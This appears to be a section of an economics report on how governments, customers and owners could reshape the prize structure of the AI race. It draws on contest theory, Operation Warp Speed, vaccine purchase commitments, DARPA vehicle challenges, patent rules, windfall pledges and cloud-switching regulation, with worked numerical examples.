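Much of this verdict follows from how Gan set up the model. His labs can't respond to what an auditor discovers about a rival, and he does not model how well audits work. Fudenberg and Koh give auditors a more useful role. An evaluator working inside a lab, as METR has done at Anthropic, could report progress on unreleased models, which would shorten the time the lab could race without its rivals knowing. That would make pacing easier to sustain without changing the prizes. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may not learn of the progress in time to respond.

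## Changing the prize structure

Governments, large customers and the owners of AI laboratories can change the reward for each place in a race. They first need to decide what they want from the race, because a structure that produces the most research may not produce the safest result.

### Choosing the aim

| Aim | Structure that usually suits it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Most total effort | A single prize | Several prizes if contestants dislike risk or extreme luck is common |
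| Best single result | A single prize | Several prizes if they are needed to attract able entrants |
| Novel ideas | A single prize | Little evidence either way outside one contest |
| A working product soon | Several suppliers, funded in parallel | One at a time if the need is not urgent |
| Careful developers | A small gap between places and low decisiveness | Fails if it attracts too many new developers |

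In the earlier models, convex costs were an argument for several prizes. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, found that this argument disappears when contestants choose how risky their work is as well as how hard they try. A single prize then draws the most expected effort whatever the shape of costs. A likely reason is that contestants who want to be unpredictable can choose riskier work instead of varying their effort, which convex costs discourage. Because the finding is about effort, it offers little reassurance to a sponsor who fears reckless gambles.

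*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) compared a single prize with the same total shared by the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, though novel work may not be useful. Teams responded much more than individuals. Teams competing for the single prize scored 25 per cent higher on novelty, according to NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition*. But teams had 40 per cent more combined expertise than individuals, so their stronger response may partly reflect who joined teams.

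A sponsor who only needs somebody to solve a problem faces a different choice, between attracting more people and spending less. Suppose two researchers each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a software fault, and the sponsor has 100 to offer. With a single prize, drawn by lot if both succeed, each can expect to win 37.5 on average. If the first finder gets 60 and a second finder 40, each can expect 27.5. The single prize therefore attracts more people to search, but if both would have searched anyway, it costs the sponsor an average of 75 instead of 55.

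Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, proved the general result that a single prize gives the highest chance of success but doesn't always leave the sponsor best off once the prize is paid. That exception matters only when the size of the prize is fixed. In the example, a single prize of 73.3 would give the researchers the same incentive as the split, at the same expected cost.

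### Contracts for several suppliers

A buyer can raise the second prize directly by promising to buy from more than one supplier. The American government did this in May 2020 with Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It backed six candidates using three kinds of technology and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the first two vaccines completed their trials in ten months and that four of the six eventually won approval.

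Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Under a winner-take-all contract, Moderna could have lost the whole reward by finishing a week behind. Instead, each company had a contract to deliver 200 million doses by March 2021.

The programme raised the total reward and the number of serious entrants as well as the second prize. The economic case for it was that delay was expensive. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, so ending it one day sooner would have covered the programme's budget, usually estimated at $18 billion. Backing several candidates also guards against failure, though less so if they share a flaw. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would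 rise from 33 per cent with one candidate to 91 per cent with six.

This approach fails when the buyer pays for inventions but can't get enough of them made. By the end of January 2021, the United States had received only 63 million doses, because factories, materials and trained workers were scarce. The effort was also expensive, with at least $20 billion committed by mid-March 2021, mostly to the six companies, according to *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report from GAO, the government's auditor. When time is less pressing, D'Souza and colleagues recommend trying the most promising idea first, so that later work can learn from earlier failures. They also doubt that a government can keep up such an effort without an emergency, and Operation Warp Speed lasted less than a year in its original form.

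By July 2025, the American defence department had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four prizes were equal but small, since even the full amount would have been only 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue for 2025. Larger contracts of this kind would help keep several laboratories in business, but they are designed to speed up development, which would be a drawback for a government that wanted a slower race.

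### Payment in proportion to results

The economist William Masters, who co-authored the experiments on shared prizes described earlier, has proposed paying inventors of new farming methods for Africa in proportion to the measured gains from each method. Lower-ranked entrants would earn more, and small leads would matter less. Judging by those experiments, this should attract more entrants, especially weaker ones, but it should not make people who would have entered anyway work much harder.

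Donors tried something similar with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers would receive for supplying poor countries. Each manufacturer's share depended on how much it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the 200 million target, could earn the same share of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer signed on those terms in 2010.

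The scheme paid two firms equally for equal supply, but it is weak evidence about a race to invent something because GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines. The money mainly gave them a reason to build factories and sell cheaply. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, after the first two had been selling under the scheme for a decade, so paying in proportion to supply did not remove the advantage of being early.

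Paying by results also requires a result that someone can measure and that firms can't easily fake. Doses are easy to count. If a government paid AI developers according to their models' scores on a test, the developers would have reason to train for the test. Paying them based on sales would mostly repeat what the market already does.

### Ranked prizes and a larger purse

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, has run vehicle contests with both winner-take-all and ranked prizes. In 2005, it offered $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 132-mile desert course fastest, and nothing to the others. Five vehicles finished, with Stanford's first and Carnegie Mellon's about 11 minutes behind. For the 2007 contest, on mock city streets, DARPA offered $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $500,000 for third. Six vehicles finished, with Carnegie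 Mellon's first and Stanford's second.

The second-place ratio therefore rose from zero to 0.5. But crediting the ranked prizes with the results would be a mistake, because city driving was a harder task, the teams had two more years of experience, and DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each for development before the 2007 race.

DARPA also added the lower prizes without reducing the first, which brought the 2007 total to $3.5 million. In Clark and Riis's raffle, extended to a third draw, 11 identical teams put in total effort worth $1.82 million under the 2005 prizes and $2.98 million under the 2007 prizes. With a single prize of $3.5 million, they would put in $3.18 million. The predicted increase therefore comes entirely from the larger purse, and dividing the purse reduces effort slightly.

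Anyone trying to make a race less intense with a second prize can make the same mistake. Suppose three firms compete in a lottery contest for 100 units, and entering costs each firm 10.

| Prizes | Firms that enter | Total spending on the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 66.7 |
| 60 and 40 | 3 | 46.7 |
| 100 and 40 | 4 | 91.7 |

As in the earlier lottery example, moving 40 units from first place to second reduces spending. But adding 40 units to second place from outside raises spending by more than a third, mostly because a fourth firm can now cover its entry cost. A government can easily add a second prize from its own budget, but it can lower the first prize only if it has some control over what the market pays.

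### Patents for more than one inventor

Normally, only the winner of a patent race gets the patent. According to MIT Sloan researcher Neil Thompson, firms that lose are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, while winning leads to 14 per cent more follow-on research.

de Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989), in *The case for permissive patents*, argued for allowing several prizes. Under their scheme, the patent office would keep a register open for a time after the first application. Anyone who independently made the same invention and applied before the register closed would also get a patent, but imitators who had done no research would not. This raises the second prize and lowers the first, because the patent holders then compete for customers.

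The argument depends on how much inventors lose from sharing compared with how much customers gain. Suppose demand is a straight line and a monopolist earns 100 from an invention. The monopolist's high price causes a loss to society of 50, because some people who would have paid more than the cost of production go without. With two sellers who each choose how much to produce, the standard model gives these totals.

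| | One patent holder | Two patent holders |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each | 100 | 44.4 |
| Combined profit | 100 | 88.9 |
| Loss to society from high prices | 50 | 22.2 |

A second seller reduces combined profit by 11 per cent and the loss to society by 56 per cent. The patent office can therefore lengthen patents enough to attract the same number of firms into the race and still leave society better off. This works if unit costs do not fall with scale and demand does not have an unusual shape.

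*On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2010) objects that sharing could turn the race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. A firm has less reason to hurry if arriving later pays almost as well. In the example, a second firm would be willing to spend 40 on repeating the invention to earn 44.4, but society would gain only 27.8 from the lower price, a net loss of 12.2. In the paper's model, winner-take-all patents are better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

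The two sides disagree less about very difficult inventions. In De Meza and colleagues' model, a single patent is also better when each firm has only a small chance of success and patents last equally long under both rules. The larger prize then attracts more firms, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. Large economies of scale can also favour a single patent, and AI models have high fixed costs. Patent reform would affect only part of the AI race, because laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

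### Taxing or sharing what the winner gains

A windfall clause lowers the first prize, and it can raise the loser's payoff if the money benefits everyone. In Bova and colleagues' model, the winner gives away a fixed share. A pledge can instead apply only to profits above a threshold, so it costs a firm little unless its profits are enormous.

In the earlier example, the commercial prizes are 60 and 40, and first place has a 5 per cent chance of also bringing 1,000. If both firms pledge half of any profit above 50, the expected value of first place falls from 110 to 80 while second place still earns 40, so the gap shrinks from 70 to 40. Most of that reduction comes from the prize of 1,000, but the pledge covers that prize only if the prize is money. A firm can't donate half of a decisive military advantage, and a winner powerful enough to have one might be able to ignore its promise.

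Naudé and Dimitri proposed a lower tax for a friendly AI than for a dangerous one. In the earlier example of their model, the stronger team spends 20 on the race. A 25 per cent tax on the first prize would cut that to 10, and a 50 per cent tax would keep the team out of the race. But a tax based on safety would be charged after the system exists. A team that wrongly believes its system is safe expects to pay little, and nobody may be left to collect the tax after a catastrophe. Firms could also move to a country that taxes them less.

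OpenAI has moved away from this approach. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the shares. The nonprofit now gains more from ordinary success, but other shareholders would keep about three-quarters of an extraordinary windfall. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Such gifts could be very large, but they do not change other shareholders' reward for winning.

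### Rules that make switching easier

Competition rules can stop an early leader from keeping customers who would prefer a rival. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to another provider and bans switching charges from January 2027.

Making it easier for customers to switch raises the second prize only if the runner-up later overtakes the leader. Suppose two firms compete for 100 units of revenue in each of two years. If switching is hard, the first year's leader gets 60 in both years, so the runner-up gets 80 in total. If switching is easy, the firm with the better product each year gets 80. The first year's runner-up then gets 100 in total if it has the better product in the second year, and 40 if it doesn't.

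| | Switching is hard | Switching is easy |
|---|---|---|
| The firms swap places in the second year | 120 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| The same firm leads in both years | 120 and 80 | 160 and 40 |

In the first row, easier switching raises the second-place ratio from 0.67 to 1. In the second, it lowers the ratio to 0.25, because customers who can move freely respond more to differences in quality. Rules that make switching easier shorten the reward for an old lead but increase the reward for a current one. Leads in AI have recently lasted only months, which is a reason to adopt such rules. If one developer pulled permanently ahead, though, they would help it take everyone else's customers.

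### When sponsors compete for entrants

A sponsor that shares its prizes may lose contestants to one that doesn't. This is surprising, because contestants keep more of the money when prizes are shared and so should prefer those contests.

Suppose two sponsors each run a lottery contest with 100 units to award, and three identical contestants each enter one of the two. Contestants choose at random, with probabilities that make both contests equally attractive. If both sponsors offer a single prize, each expects 27 units of effort. If one of them splits its prize 60/40, the average number of contestants it attracts rises only from 1.5 to 1.54, while its expected effort falls to 10. If both split their prizes 60/40, either can raise its expected effort from about 10 to 26 by returning to a single prize.

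Azmat and Möller found in 2009 that two sponsors with equal budgets should still choose the contests that draw the most effort. In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), Deng, Gafni and colleagues extended this result to any number of sponsors, unequal budgets and many more winning rules. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* found the same when contestants' abilities are private and costs are linear. In that setting, a single prize is each sponsor's best choice for a wide range of aims based on effort, whatever the others do.

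The best prize structure depends on the sponsor's aim. A sponsor who wants as many sufficiently skilled entrants as possible should give equal prizes to the first few places. Deng and colleagues report that Stouras and co-authors also found that a sponsor seeking the best single entry will offer several prizes if the entry's quality depends strongly on effort.

Investors, customers and governments act as sponsors of the AI race, and many of them want the most capable system as soon as possible. A government that divides its contracts evenly can't make the other sponsors do the same, and they may get more of what they want by continuing to reward the leader. A tax or purchasing rule that applied to all of them would avoid this problem, but in a race between countries, more than one government would have to agree to it.
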